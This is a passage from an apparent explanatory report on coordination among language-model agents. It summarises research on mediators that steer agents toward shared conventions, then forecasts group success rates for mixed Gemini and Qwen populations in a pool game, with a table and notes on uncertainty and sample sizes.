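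The mediator in that work knows the players' payoffs. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) presents one that has to learn them from the outcomes of play while it steers the players with payments and recommendations. Over T rounds, its average payment shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. Both results assume that the players keep learning. Frozen agents would respond only if their policies already took payments into account.

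In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mediator for language models by reinforcement learning, using only the group's welfare as the reward. In small games, it did better than no mediator or one that always intervened, and about as well as mid-ranking mediators written by hand. It learned to intervene where the models failed to coordinate and not to intervene where they coordinated on their own. However, it worked poorly when the models' prompts differed from those in its training, which is a serious limitation because the models in a mixed population would probably have many different prompts.

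In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make one convention the only stable outcome within a team of language models. Their method rewards randomness, as in the example with two levers and an entropy reward, and they prove that a single equilibrium remains if this reward is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on one another. One version keeps the models frozen and learns to adjust their prompts. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points over similar methods on reasoning and planning tests. Some of this gain may come from better prompts helping each model individually, rather than from a stable convention. The method also needs control over every agent's prompt, which a platform shared by rival companies would not normally have.

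### What developers can forecast

A developer who knows the payoffs or success rates for each mix of agents can forecast how often groups will succeed at different market shares. Suppose a platform forms random groups of six from Gemini and Qwen agents to play the pool game. If 10 percent of the agents are Qwen, 53 percent of groups contain no Qwen agent and should succeed. Another 35 percent contain exactly one and succeed 37 percent of the time, and nearly all the rest fail. The forecast success rate is about 0.53 + 0.35 × 0.37 = 0.66.

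| Share of Qwen agents | Forecast from tests with copies | Forecast from mixed groups | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 82% | 78–86% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 60–72% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 35–48% |

The second column averages the success rates of all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups, weighted by each model's share. These averages are too high because one Qwen agent can make five others fail. The range reflects only the uncertainty about groups with one Qwen agent, which played 30 games. The all-Gemini rate is also uncertain, since 60 successes in 60 games are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

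The table also shows that the result is sensitive to the mix. Raising Qwen's share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the success rate by 16 points, more than the width of either range. Knowing that a few agents of one type can sharply lower the success rate may be more useful to a developer than a single figure for the current market.

A point forecast of where the population will end up requires much more information: the exact model versions and prompts, their starting shares, which agents meet, how users switch and whether the agents learn. The forecaster also needs enough runs of each mix. Mammadli and colleagues found that the number of detectable differences between models levelled off only at about 150 runs per pairing. With 150 runs per mix, testing all 210 mixes of five models in groups of six would take 31,500 games for a single risk level and a single prompt.

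Near a boundary between basins, even complete information may yield only probabilities, because a few chance encounters or a small committed minority can decide the result. A forecast can also change the outcome. If model A has 38 percent of the market in the two-model example, the correct forecast is that B will win. But if a trusted analyst predicts that A will win, and this leads 4 percent of users to switch to A, then A will win.
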